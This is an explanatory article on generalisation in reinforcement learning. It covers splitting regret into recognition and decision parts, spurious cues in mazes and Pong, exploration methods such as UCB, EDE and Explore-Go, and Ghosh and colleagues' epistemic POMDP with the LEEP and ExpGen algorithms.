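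The agents differ in how the image is prepared before it reaches the network, and this preparation counts as part of the encoder. Hüyük and colleagues scaled rewards so that regret is at most 1. The ± figures show the spread over five repeats.

| What the agent sees | Training regret | Generalisation regret | Recognition part | Decision part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.002 | 0.911 ± 0.171 | 0.264 ± 0.388 | 0.647 ± 0.365 |
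| True door hidden among false ones of the same colour | 0.070 | 0.837 ± 0.157 | 0.607 ± 0.227 | 0.230 ± 0.217 |
| Colours hidden | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True door and colours both hidden | 0.279 | 0.279 ± 0.121 | 0.256 ± 0.101 | 0.023 ± 0.028 |
| Everything, with a separate code for each object in each colour | 0.002 | 0.968 ± 0.059 | 0.536 ± 0.342 | 0.432 ± 0.297 |

The agent that saw everything failed on grey doors even though it could see where they were. Its encoder represented a grey maze very differently from a red one with the door in the same place, and its decision policy had never encountered the grey kind in training. Training a new decision policy on top of the old encoder recovered 0.647, so the representation still contained most of what the task requires. Hüyük and colleagues call such a representation over-specific. It includes irrelevant detail along with the essentials, so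 the decision policy treats equivalent situations as unrelated.

The true door was hidden among false ones, and the agent could identify it only by colour, which was no help in the grey mazes. A new decision policy recovered only 0.230. This representation is under-specific, meaning that it lacks something the task needs, here because a spurious cue had been enough in training.

The perfect score with colours hidden is more a check on the procedure than a finding, because hiding the colours makes the training and test images identical. The agent with both door and colours hidden also sees the same images in training and testing, so its generalisation gap is 0, yet it has a regret of 0.279. It still did far better on the grey mazes than the agent that saw everything, because it had never had colours to rely on.

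This agent also helps to interpret the 0.607. In a grey maze, the agent with only the door hidden sees the same picture as the one with both door and colours hidden. A regret of 0.279 is therefore attainable from that picture, so the hidden door can account for only about that much of the 0.607. The other 0.33 or so arose after the filter, either because the network had learned colour features that were useless on grey images or because the new decision policy was poorly trained.

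The diagnosis is meant to guide repairs. For an over-specific representation, Hüyük and colleagues suggest algorithms that learn to ignore irrelevant differences between images, and for an under-specific one, extra training objectives that push the encoder to extract what matters. They tried a simpler repair on the agent that saw everything, cutting the number of channels in its representation from 64. Decision regret fell as intended, but the smaller encoder came to rely on the colour of the door, recognition regret rose, and total regret did not improve. Recognition regret rose only slightly down to 16 channels, so they propose starting with 16 and tackling the irrelevant detail first.

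### Pong

For Pong, the team removed all chance from the game and ended each episode at the first point, so a memorised sequence of moves wins every time. They added a progress bar that counts frames, as a spurious cue, and distracting pictures that a randomly initialised network generates from the positions of the ball and paddles. In one test, the game runs for up to 21 frames before play begins, without advancing the bar. The other test uses new distracting pictures. The table gives generalisation regret, with its recognition and decision parts in brackets.

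| What the agent sees | New starting positions | New distractions |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.655 (0.003 + 0.652) | 0.699 (0.002 + 0.696) |
| Game and distractions | 0.001 | 0.642 (0.001 + 0.641) |
| Counter only | 0.954 (0.737 + 0.217) | 0.023 (0.002 + 0.021) |
| Game only | 0.001 | 0.006 |

As planned, the agent that saw only the counter is under-specific, and the agent that saw the game and distractions is over-specific. An agent without the counter coped with new starts, which suggests that the agent that saw everything had come to rely on the counter. Yet almost all of its regret is decision regret, because its encoder still passed on the ball and the paddles and the decision policy ignored them. An agent can depend on a spurious cue without having an under-specific representation.

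Whether a representation counts as over- or under-specific also depends on the test. In a variant of the three-state example, an encoder reads only the time, and the agent always starts in state 1 instead of state 0 when tested. A new fixed sequence of actions solves this test, so all of the regret, 3.837, is decision regret, and Hüyük and colleagues call the encoder over-specific. In Pong, an encoder that reads only the time is under-specific, because the starts vary and no fixed sequence works for all of them.

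Ordinary Pong has a built-in spurious cue. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can position its own paddle by watching the opponent's. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) that an image-based agent failed even to catch the ball when the opponent was invisible but still playing. Maps of the pixels that influenced the agent's choices did not reveal this problem, since they highlighted the ball and both paddles. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes an agent that won over 95% of the time while hardly attending to the ball before its winning shot. That agent seemed to exploit the game's predictability, much as the counter-only agent does.

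*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports that Pong agents given the positions of objects instead of an image also learn to follow the opponent. These agents had the ball's position, so the fault was in how they chose actions. Delfosse and colleagues corrected it by removing the distance to the opponent from the agent's inputs. For image-based agents, retraining only the decision policy with the opponent hidden would show whether the encoder had kept information about the ball.

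### When the retraining itself falls short

Poor retraining can distort the split between recognition regret and decision regret, as well as the total. If the new decision policy is worse than the best one for the old encoder, B is too low, and some decision regret is counted as recognition regret.

The last agent in the maze table has a separate code for each object in each colour, which makes colour hard to ignore. Hüyük and colleagues describe this representation as extremely over-specific. By their definition, its regret should be mostly decision regret, but the recognition part is larger, at 0.536 against 0.432. The encoder may have turned codes it had never seen into useless features, or the learning algorithm may have failed to find a good decision policy within its 50,000 steps. We cannot tell which from the three returns. With spreads of about 0.3 over five repeats, the recognition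 part could also be larger by chance. The team doubled the repeats to ten for the experiment with small representations because training was unstable.

### Measuring without retraining

The method also requires training in the test environment, which people often cannot do before deploying an agent. Those who can may prefer to use the retrained agent instead of the original. The split is therefore mainly useful for research on training methods, and several groups have looked for measurements that need less access to the test environment.

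Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measure how easily one can tell from the representation which training level the agent is in. They write I for this mutual information and prove that, for n training levels,

generalisation gap ≤ √(2D² · I / n)

where D is at least twice the largest possible return in absolute value. With returns between 0 and 1 and 200 training levels, a representation that always gives the level away has I = ln 200 ≈ 5.3, and the gap can be at most 0.46. If I is 1, the limit is 0.2. The test levels have to come from the same distribution as the training levels, which excludes the grey mazes. And the bound is on the gap, so the agent with door and colours hidden would pass easily despite its regret.

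For yes-or-no bets, Bennett (2026), in *Regret Is Weighted Forgetting*, calculates the exact minimum regret that any policy must incur with a given representation. Suppose an encoder cannot distinguish two equally common situations, and "yes" is right 90% of the time in one and 20% of the time in the other. Always betting "yes" is optimal in the first situation. In the second, it succeeds 20% of the time when 80% was possible, losing three quarters of the attainable success. The average regret is therefore 0.375, compared with 0.444 for always betting "no". This calculation requires knowing the right answer for every situation, which is rarely possible for a long game.

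Another approach is to give the agent a correct description of the scene. *See, Symbolize, Act* (Baghel and Chopra, 2026) did this with vision-language models, which take both images and text. At Pong, Claude-4-Sonnet scored −16 from images alone and −1 when it also received the true positions of the objects. Two other results make it hard to attribute the whole 15-point gap to recognition regret. When the model first had to list the positions itself, it scored −3, so it could read the image fairly well once prompted. With true positions and no image it scored only −14, so accurate positions were not enough on their own. Each score averages only two runs. Listing positions does not always help, either. In Space Invaders, a more crowded game, it halved GPT-4o's score from 130 to 65.

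Agents that plan with a learned model of the world can fail in a third way, by mispredicting what their actions will do. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 300 candidate action sequences from the same simulator state and replaced the model's predictions with encodings of the real outcomes. For one model on a task with a jointed arm, this raised the correlation between its ranking of the candidates and the true ranking from 0.464 to 0.975, so most of the fault lay in prediction. On a task with a cube, the ranking remained close to uninformative even with real outcomes, which suggests a problem with the representation or with how the model measures distance from its goal.

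Min and colleagues also found that a smaller error can do more harm than a larger one. They split prediction error into a part shared by all candidates and a part that differs between them. The shared part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task, but in six of those 14, correcting only the smaller part led to better choices. An error that affects all candidates alike may hardly change their ranking, which is a good reason to measure faults by how much they reduce return.

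### New appearances and new rules

Hiding a colour leaves the best action unchanged, so a failure on grey doors clearly shows a fault in the agent. A failure after the rules change is harder to interpret. If the controls in Pong were reversed, for example, the encoder's output would still contain everything important, and a new decision policy would recover the lost return. The whole loss would be decision regret, even though the representation might contain no irrelevant detail and the old decisions were good under the old rules.

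*Where It Breaks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers both kinds of change, using a language model trained to play Pac-Man from a text description of the maze. On eight unseen mazes of the same kind as in training, the agent went from clearing none of 96 attempts to clearing 78. Two versions of the agent that had cleared 77 and 61 of 96 attempts on that stage cleared none on the next, which had larger mazes of a different shape and 192 pellets instead of 118. Misread images cannot explain this failure, because the agent received positions and available exits as text. Retraining the agent on the new stage would give an estimate of its regret, but the estimate would combine faults the agent already had with whatever it still had to learn about the new stage.

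Some faults lie outside both the encoder and the decision policy, so freezing the network and retraining parts of it would not expose them. In a later version of the agent, the model picks a route from a screenshot and a list of options, and ordinary software follows it. With the model unchanged, better safety checks and a rule that the software keep to the chosen route raised the number of games completed on one map from 40 to 62 out of 64.

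Training used active learning to choose starting points. In the last stage, the text-based agent often resumed from positions saved shortly before it had died, which concentrated practice on difficult moments. It won all 192 games in one separately sampled batch. But of the 132 games in that batch that resumed from such positions in the final stage, 96 began with at most 15 pellets left, including 48 with only one. Wang and colleagues therefore judged the agent by games played from the beginning.

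## A grid with a moved start: how exploration in training affects unseen cases

Resuming games from saved positions gave the Pac-Man agent practice in situations it would otherwise rarely have met. Exploration can provide similar practice. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) demonstrates this in a grid so simple that the agent needs neither images nor a neural network.

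### The grid

The grid is five squares by five. In training, the agent always starts in the top left corner, and the goal is in the top right corner. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode, and every other step gives a reward of −0.04. In testing, the agent starts in the bottom left corner and everything else stays the same. The best possible return is 1.88 in training, where the goal is four moves away, and 1.72 in testing, where it is eight moves away. Episodes last at most 250 steps, so an agent that never finds the goal has a return of −10 and a test regret of 11.72.

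The agent learns by Q-learning. For each square s and action a, it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted return from taking that action and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each move, it shifts the estimate slightly towards

r + 0.9 · (max over a′) Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward and s′ is the next square. Knowledge of the goal therefore spreads backwards, one square at a time.

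Jiang and colleagues compared two ways of exploring. Under the ε-greedy rule, the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest estimate. Under the count-based rule, UCB (short for "upper confidence bound"), it takes the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · √(ln t / N(s, a))

where t is the number of steps so far, N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a on square s, and c sets the strength of the bonus. Suppose that after 10,000 steps the agent has moved right from a certain square 1,000 times and down only 10 times. With c = 45, the bonus is 4.3 for moving right and 43.2 for moving down, so the agent moves down. By Lopes and Montesano's definition, only UCB is active learning, because ε-greedy exploration relies on random movements.

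The team tried ten values of ε from 0 to 0.9 and ten values of c from 5 to 50, with 100 runs of 1,000 episodes for each. They then measured the regret of the learned policy with exploration switched off. At the settings that did best in testing, ε = 0.9 and c = 45, both rules quickly brought training regret close to zero. In testing, UCB found the best route with hardly any variation between runs. The ε-greedy agents did far worse on average, and their results varied widely.

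The agent knows exactly which square it is on, and its table has four separate estimates for each square, so poor image recognition cannot explain this failure. In Hüyük and colleagues' terms, recognition regret is zero and all the regret is decision regret. Unlike the agent in the T-maze, this one doesn't need a memory, because one fixed move per square is enough to reach the goal from anywhere.

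To reach zero regret in training, the agent needs to learn the right move on only four squares, all in the top row. From the bottom left corner, it could go straight up and then follow the route it already knows, so the test requires the right move on only four more. With ε = 0.9, the agent moves almost at random and must have crossed those squares many times in 1,000 episodes, so the problem is more likely that its estimates there were still inaccurate. Jiang and colleagues point out that every episode restarts in the same corner, so estimates for distant squares improve slowly. They also cite a theoretical result that the less often the agent tries its least-tried action, the more steps Q-learning needs. UCB steers the agent towards these rarely tried actions.

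Two methods that learn from an entire route at once also beat ε-greedy Q-learning, even with simple exploration, although neither matched UCB. The ε-greedy agent's regret therefore probably comes partly from how slowly Q-learning passes information back from the goal, and not only from how the agent explores.

### EDE: exploring where the estimates are uncertain

In a video game, almost every image is new, so counting visits helps little. Jiang and colleagues developed EDE (Exploration via Distributional Ensemble), which instead uses the uncertainty in a neural network's estimates. Uncertainty is epistemic if more data would remove it and aleatoric if it comes from chance in the environment. A family of levels adds a lot of aleatoric uncertainty, because the agent often cannot tell which level it is in, and the same action may earn a reward in one level but not in another.

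EDE's network has five output parts, or heads. For each action, each head predicts the whole distribution of possible returns in the form of 200 quantiles, from the worst outcomes to the best. The heads start with different random weights and train on different batches of data, so they tend to disagree where data is scarce. EDE then calculates

epistemic uncertainty = average, over quantiles, of the variance between heads

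aleatoric uncertainty = variance, between quantiles, of the average over heads

Here is an example with two heads and two quantiles.

| Action | Head 1 predicts | Head 2 predicts | Average | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Right | 0.2 or 0.4 | 0.6 or 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The heads all predict that going left has a random outcome, which more attempts would not change. Their predictions for going right differ, so the agent can learn something by trying it. An agent that explored according to total uncertainty would keep going left. EDE goes right because it adds a multiple of the square root of the epistemic part of the uncertainty to each action's average. In the experiments, exploring by epistemic uncertainty alone gave clearly better scores than exploring by total uncertainty.

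EDE also runs 64 copies of the agent in parallel, with multiples ranging from about 0.5 to about 18. Some copies therefore keep exploring widely after the network has learned a good policy for the training levels.

On the easy version of Procgen, EDE's median score in 2023 was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the algorithm it builds on. Its mean score was similar to that of IDAAC, then the leading method. The results for individual games were very uneven. In the table, the figures for random play on held-out levels come from Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*

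| Game | EDE, training | EDE, held-out | IDAAC, training | IDAAC, held-out | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgeball | 15.9 | 13.3 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| StarPilot | 46.9 | 49.6 | 38.6 | 37.0 | 1.7 |
| BigFish | 27.5 | 22.1 | 21.8 | 18.5 | 0.8 |
| CoinRun | 6.6 | 6.7 | 9.8 | 9.4 | 3.3 |
| Heist | 7.2 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Miner | 1.1 | 0.7 | 11.5 | 9.5 | 1.2 |

Of the eight methods compared on 16 games, EDE had the highest held-out score in four games and the lowest in eight. Jiang and colleagues tuned EDE only on BigFish, whereas IDAAC had settings tuned for each game. In Miner, EDE hardly learned to play even the training levels. In Heist, it did well in training but failed to generalise, scoring below random play on held-out levels. Jiang and colleagues attribute the poor results in Miner, Heist, Chaser and Maze to the long-range planning these games require.

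The successes are also harder to interpret than the grid result. In Dodgeball, EDE beat IDAAC by about 10 points on held-out levels, but it also beat IDAAC by 11 points in training. Better exploration may have made the agent better at the game overall, without helping it specifically on new levels. In the grid, both rules had almost no training regret, so a difference in training performance cannot explain the difference in testing.

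EDE's other test was Crafter, a survival game resembling Minecraft. Crafter generates a new world for every episode, so it tests learning across many worlds, without a separate held-out set. After a million steps, EDE scored 11.7%, compared with 4.3% for the same algorithm with its original exploration and 12.1% for a specialised, much larger network. Human experts score 50.5%, according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025). The score combines success rates for 22 achievements and favours rare ones, which suits an agent that seeks out unfamiliar situations. Raising one success rate from 0 to 1% adds as much as raising it from 49% to 99%.

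Researchers still use both benchmarks. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) uses Crafter to compare agents that learn a world model, with the same budget of a million steps. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) reports that a penalty favouring simpler functions in the policy network improved generalisation in four Procgen games. That method does not alter exploration, so exploring more is only one way to improve held-out scores.

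### Reachable and unreachable levels

*Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of test level. A level is reachable if some sequence of actions in training could have led to its starting state. A level that starts in the bottom left corner of the grid is reachable, because the agent could have walked there during training. A level with a new background colour is unreachable, because the agent cannot change the background.

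Exploration helps with reachable levels. During training, the agent could have practised in every state that it can encounter in such a level, so a policy that acts optimally in all reachable states has zero regret there. A memorised table of moves would do just as well, and Weltevrede's team concede that "generalisation" may not be the best word for this.

The argument for unreachable levels is less direct. In the example, the agent starts at the end of one arm of a cross and has to reach the centre. There are four training levels, each with its own starting arm and background colour. On the shortest routes, each colour always goes with the same action. Against a blue background, for instance, the right move is always down. An agent that practises only these routes can learn to choose its moves by colour, and will then have no basis for choosing a move when the background is white. But the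 agent can also step from the end of one arm to the end of the next. If it explores the blue level from every arm, it finds that any of the four moves can be right against blue, so colour stops being a useful cue. Exploration thus has an effect similar to data augmentation, because the agent sees the same situation in several colours.

The training method Explore-Go applies this idea. At the start of each training episode, a separate exploration policy moves the agent around for a random number of steps. The main agent then takes over, treats its current position as the start, and learns only from what happens next. Testing does not include this exploration phase. Over 100 runs on the cross, the standard algorithm PPO mastered the training levels but did not consistently generalise to a white background. With Explore-Go added, it learned more slowly, reached similar training performance and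 performed significantly better on the white background.

Explore-Go made no clear difference in 11 of the 16 Procgen games, seemed to help in three and seemed to hurt in two. The team suspect that their exploration policy found too few interesting new positions.

Later experiments were more encouraging. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) trained agents on 200 levels of Four Rooms, a grid of four rooms joined by doorways, and tested them on 200 unreachable levels with new doorways and goals. Explore-Go improved test performance for both PPO and DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. It also helped in a first-person maze, where the goal had four possible positions in training and 14 in testing.

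The same study found that exploring more is not enough. The researchers combined count-based bonuses with EDE's method of running parallel copies with different amounts of exploration. This agent explored more of Four Rooms than the Explore-Go agent but did worse on unreachable levels, and its value estimates were less accurate. Weltevrede and colleagues think the inaccurate estimates caused the worse performance. The estimate for one state depends on the estimate for the next, and an agent that is only exploring often moves on without finding out how much reward good play from there would earn. The Explore-Go agent tries to earn reward from each new position, which makes its estimates more accurate. When the researchers also trained it on the steps from the exploration phase, its estimates and test performance got worse. They acknowledge that these experiments do not fully separate the effect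 of accuracy from that of coverage.

### Costs and limits

Exploration uses up training steps. In Four Rooms, where an episode lasts at most 100 steps, Explore-Go used up to 50 of them for exploration, and the main agent learned nothing from those steps. Explore-Go still performed better with the same total number of steps, but in several Procgen games its main effect was to slow training. EDE's five heads make it about 2.4 times slower to run than QR-DQN.

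An exploring agent also collects less reward while it learns. In the grid, with c = 45, the UCB bonus for an action the agent has tried 1,000 times is still more than twice the largest possible return, so the agent keeps making moves that its experience indicates are worse. This is acceptable in a simulation, where only the final policy matters, but not where cumulative regret counts.

The grid is a favourable case for exploration because training and testing differ only in the starting square. Jiang and colleagues also tried a seven-by-seven grid where, only in testing, wind pushes the agent two squares off course with a probability of 40%. UCB again did better than ε-greedy exploration. But the wind pushes the agent only onto squares it could have visited in training, so this also tests whether it learned what to do there.

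Exploration cannot remove a correlation that holds in every state of every training level. In Hüyük and colleagues' training mazes, a red door is always at the north end of the wall, so however thoroughly an agent explores, it has no reason to stop relying on colour.

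## The robot zookeeper: why the best policy in training can fail in a new environment

An agent may still be unsure of something when it reaches a new level, however much it explored in training. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) asked how an agent should act given that uncertainty. They found that the policy with the best results in training can be the wrong one for a new environment, even one from the same distribution as the training environments.

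In the zookeeper example, a robot has to find the otters. It trains in a few zoos and then has to work in a new one. It can look through the enclosure windows, which succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map, which always shows the right enclosure but doesn't help if the robot misreads it.

In training, the robot sees the same few maps again and again and learns to read them perfectly. The map then succeeds every time, so a standard algorithm learns to rely on it. Suppose that the robot reads only 80% of new maps correctly. With a reward of 1 for finding the otters, and a perfect map reader as the reference policy, its regret is:

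| | Training zoos | New zoos |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the map | 0 | 0.20 |
| Looking through windows | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In every training zoo, the robot does better by reading the map than by looking through the windows. In a new zoo, looking through the windows is better until the robot has trained in enough zoos to read more than 95% of new maps correctly. Ghosh and colleagues are interested in what the robot should do before it reaches that point.

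### The epistemic POMDP

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a Markov decision process in which the agent cannot see the whole state, as when a card player cannot see the other hands. The robot can see the whole zoo map, which determines where the otters are, but its limited training data has left it unsure how to read the map. As far as it can tell, the otters could be in several places, so the zoo is in effect a POMDP for the robot, even though the environment is fully visible.

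Ghosh and colleagues turn this into a formal model, the epistemic POMDP, in four steps:

1. Start with a prior, which gives a probability to every environment the agent might face. An "environment" here is a whole family of levels with its rules, such as all zoos together with one particular way of reading their maps.
2. Use the training data to update these probabilities. The result is the posterior.
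3. At the start of each episode, draw one environment from the posterior and keep it until the episode ends.
4. Let the agent see the current state as usual, but not which environment it is in.

If the true environment comes from the prior, a policy's expected return in this model equals its expected return in the test, so the best policy for the model is the Bayes-optimal policy for the test. Bayesian reinforcement learning had long treated unknown environments this way, mostly to study how an agent should explore while it learns. Ghosh and colleagues applied the idea to an agent that has finished training and faces a single test episode.

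The best policy for a POMDP generally needs a memory, because the episode so far is evidence about the hidden part of the state. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) shows that if hidden environments require different actions at the same observation, any near-optimal agent must have a memory that distinguishes those environments.

### Guessing until right

Ghosh and colleagues tested the argument by turning image classification into a game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and names one of ten labels. The episode ends when it answers correctly. Each wrong answer gives a reward of -1, and the agent has to guess again for the same picture, up to 20 times.

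They trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with DQN, the neural-network version of Q-learning. The agent learned one fixed answer per picture. On new pictures, it was either right immediately or repeated the same wrong answer until time ran out. A lack of exploration cannot explain this failure, because the training data included the outcome of every possible guess for every training picture. Two variants matched the agent in training and beat it on new pictures. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other tried the labels from most to least likely.

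A small example shows how much is at stake. Suppose that the agent believes a new picture shows a shirt with probability 0.6, a coat with probability 0.3 and a dress with probability 0.1, and that there is no discounting. An agent that tries the labels in that order makes no mistakes if it is a shirt, one if it is a coat and two if it is a dress:

0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 wrong guesses on average

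No other policy does better, because repeating a wrong guess wastes a guess and trying a less likely label first raises the average number of guesses.

A memoryless agent sees the same picture every time, so it has to guess with the same probabilities every time. Write p(y) for its belief in label y and π(y) for the probability of guessing it. If y is the right label, the agent needs 1/π(y) guesses on average, and all but the last are wrong. Therefore

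expected wrong guesses = [sum over y of p(y)/π(y)] − 1

This is smallest when π(y) is proportional to the square root of p(y), which here means guessing shirt 47% of the time, coat 33% and dress 19%. The minimum is (√0.6 + √0.3 + √0.1)² − 1, or about 1.68.

| Policy | Wrong guesses on average |
|---|---|
| Process of elimination | 0.5 |
| Shirt first, then any of the three at random | 1.2 |
| In proportion to the square roots of the beliefs | 1.68 |
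| In proportion to the beliefs | 2 |
| All three labels equally often | 2 |
| Always shirt | no limit |

Guessing in proportion to the beliefs does no better than ignoring them. Each p(y)/π(y) is 1 when the agent guesses in proportion, so the cost is 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the beliefs are. An agent that always says "shirt" never finishes in 40% of cases, so its expected cost is infinite. With a limit of 20 guesses, it would be 8.

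If the agent had only one guess, as in ordinary classification, always saying "shirt" would be the best policy. This difference is why Ghosh and colleagues think reinforcement learning has a difficulty with generalisation that supervised learning lacks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Markovian*, make the same argument for language models that reason step by step. With four equally likely answers, a policy that cannot respond to feedback succeeds a quarter of the time, while one that eliminates wrong answers always finds the right one eventually.

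### Regret that no policy could have avoided

Regret is usually measured against a policy chosen with knowledge of the environment, which here gives the right label immediately and has a return of 0. The agent that works by elimination therefore has a regret of 0.5, although no agent with the same beliefs could have done better. Like the regret of 0.08 in the T-maze, this regret comes from missing information rather than a flaw in the agent's policy.

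*Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) splits regret as in the T-maze, into the Bayes-optimal policy's regret and the agent's additional regret. For the best memoryless agent, the total of 1.68 splits into 0.5 and 1.18, and a better policy could reduce only the 1.18. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the first part, here 0.5, the minimum Bayesian regret and treats it as a measure of how hard the problem is.

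*On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between a policy that is nearly optimal "in instance", or close to the best policy for each test environment, and one that is nearly optimal "in expectation", or close to the best single policy for the whole distribution. The paper constructs families of environments, with a total reward of at most 1, in which any policy fixed before the test has an average regret of at least 0.5 by the "in instance" standard, so it would be a mistake to blame the training method for such a regret.

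But this regret is unavoidable only given the agent's beliefs at the end of training. If more training pictures moved those beliefs to 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, the unavoidable part would fall from 0.5 to 0.12. Active learning, which here means asking for labels on the pictures the agent is least sure of, could reduce it faster than adding pictures at random.

### One episode or a hundred

Ghosh and colleagues measure regret over a single test episode. An agent that will stay in an environment for a long time should explore thoroughly, because it can keep using what it finds. An agent with one episode has only until the end of that episode to make up for the reward it lost by exploring.

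In the T-maze with a known exit worth 1 on the left and possibly an exit worth 3 on the right, looking to the right costs 0.16 if the arm is empty. If the second exit is there, it adds 1.72 to the return of that episode and every later one. Write q for the probability that it is there and N for the number of episodes. Looking pays on average if

q × 1.72 × N > (1 − q) × 0.16

q has to be more than roughly 8% for a single episode, but 0.1% is enough for a hundred episodes. An algorithm designed for long learning runs would therefore explore too much in a one-episode test.

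Training also helps an agent less when the test run is long. Ye and colleagues prove that in some families of environments, even knowing the distribution exactly reduces total regret by no more than a constant factor if the test run is long enough. They also show that training can help much more when the number of episodes is fixed.

### Nearly always optimal, and still bad

If one policy is optimal in every environment that the agent considers possible, the agent can follow it. But Ghosh and colleagues show that a policy that is optimal in *almost* every such environment can do arbitrarily badly.

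Suppose an agent can either stay, for a reward of 0, or switch. In 99% of possible environments switching earns 1, and in the other 1% it loses 200. Always switching is optimal with 99% probability, but its average reward is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.01 per step. Choosing between staying and switching at random loses half as much on average.

The best action may even be one that is optimal nowhere. Give the agent two ways to switch and two equally likely environments. The first switch earns 1 in one environment and loses 2 in the other, and the second does the reverse. Either switch loses 0.5 on average, so the best memoryless policy is to stay, although staying is the wrong choice in both environments. (The restriction to memoryless policies matters a great deal. An agent that remembers its rewards could try a switch once and learn which environment it is in. In both examples, the average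 gain from this knowledge would exceed the cost of the trial within three steps.)

Adding randomness to a standard policy can help, since the best memoryless policy is often partly random. DQN, for example, did better on new pictures when it guessed at random after its first mistake. But the randomness has to come where the agent is unsure. Suppose an agent faces ten left-or-right choices in a row. It is rewarded either for going left every time or for going right every time, without knowing which, and any other sequence returns it to the start. The best memoryless policy picks a direction at random at the first choice and then keeps to it, so each attempt succeeds half of the time. If the agent also departs from that direction 10% of the time at each later choice, its chance of success falls to 0.5 × 0.9⁹, or 19%. With 50 choices, it is 0.3%. Removing all randomness doesn't help either,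 since an agent that always goes left never succeeds when the reward is for going right.

### LEEP: four policies in place of a posterior

Nobody can compute the posterior for a video game, so Ghosh and colleagues developed an approximation, LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP). It draws four random samples from the training levels, with replacement, treats each sample as one environment the agent might face, and trains a separate policy on each.

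For every action, LEEP then takes the highest probability that any of the four policies gives it, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that three of the policies go left with probability 0.9, and the fourth goes right with probability 0.9. The highest probability is 0.9 for both directions, so the combined policy goes each way half the time. A simple average would go left 70% of the time. One policy that differs from the rest is therefore enough to make the agent try something else, while in places where all four agree, the agent follows them. Training also penalises each policy for differing from the combined policy, because four policies with nothing in common would not combine into a good one.

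The team tested LEEP on four Procgen games known for a large generalisation gap, using 200 training levels for each. LEEP clearly beat the standard algorithm PPO on unseen levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and equalled it in BigFish with less variation between runs. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's score on unseen mazes fell during training until it was lower than at the start, when the agent moved at random. LEEP avoided this decline. Four policies trained without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, so LEEP's gain did not come only from having several policies.

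LEEP did much less well in a wider test. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, ran it on all 16 Procgen games for 25 million steps, and it scored below PPO in 13 of them. In StarPilot, it scored only 3.2 on unseen levels, against 24.9 for PPO. It also scored only 5.3 on the training levels, against 29.0 for PPO, so its problem was learning to play the game at all, rather than generalising. One likely reason is that LEEP divides among four policies the training steps that PPO uses for one.

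### ExpGen: exploring when the policies disagree

When LEEP's policies disagree, the agent moves more or less at random, which is a poor way to search a maze. Zisselman and colleagues replaced these random moves with a policy trained to explore. At each step, this policy earns more reward if the current image looks less like earlier ones from the same episode. In a maze, it learns to visit every square it can reach and to avoid the goal, because reaching it would end the episode.

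They found that exploring carries over to new levels much better than reward-seeking does. The table gives the generalisation gap after training on 200 levels.

| Game | Trained to explore | Trained on the game's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1.7% | 38.8% |
| Jumper | 8.5% | 27.5% |
| Miner | 4.3% | 13.1% |

Their explanation is that the exploring policy cannot memorise where the game's rewards are, because it never encounters them in training. They call this an intuitive argument and leave open whether the exploring policy is also less sensitive to changes in how the environment responds to actions.

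The ExpGen algorithm combines this exploration policy with ten memoryless policies that seek reward. During testing, the agent takes an action if enough of the ten policies choose it. Otherwise, it explores for a random number of steps and then checks again. Randomising the number of steps prevents the agent from moving back and forth between two squares forever, with the exploration policy moving it one way and the reward-seeking policies moving it back.

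The table shows some of the scores on unseen levels. It includes versions of ExpGen with PPO and with IDAAC, because ExpGen can use any standard algorithm for its ten policies.

| Game | PPO | LEEP | ExpGen with PPO | IDAAC | ExpGen with IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 5.6 | 7.8 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| BigFish | 2.9 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 18.5 | 18.5 |
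| Plunder | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 23.3 | 23.6 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

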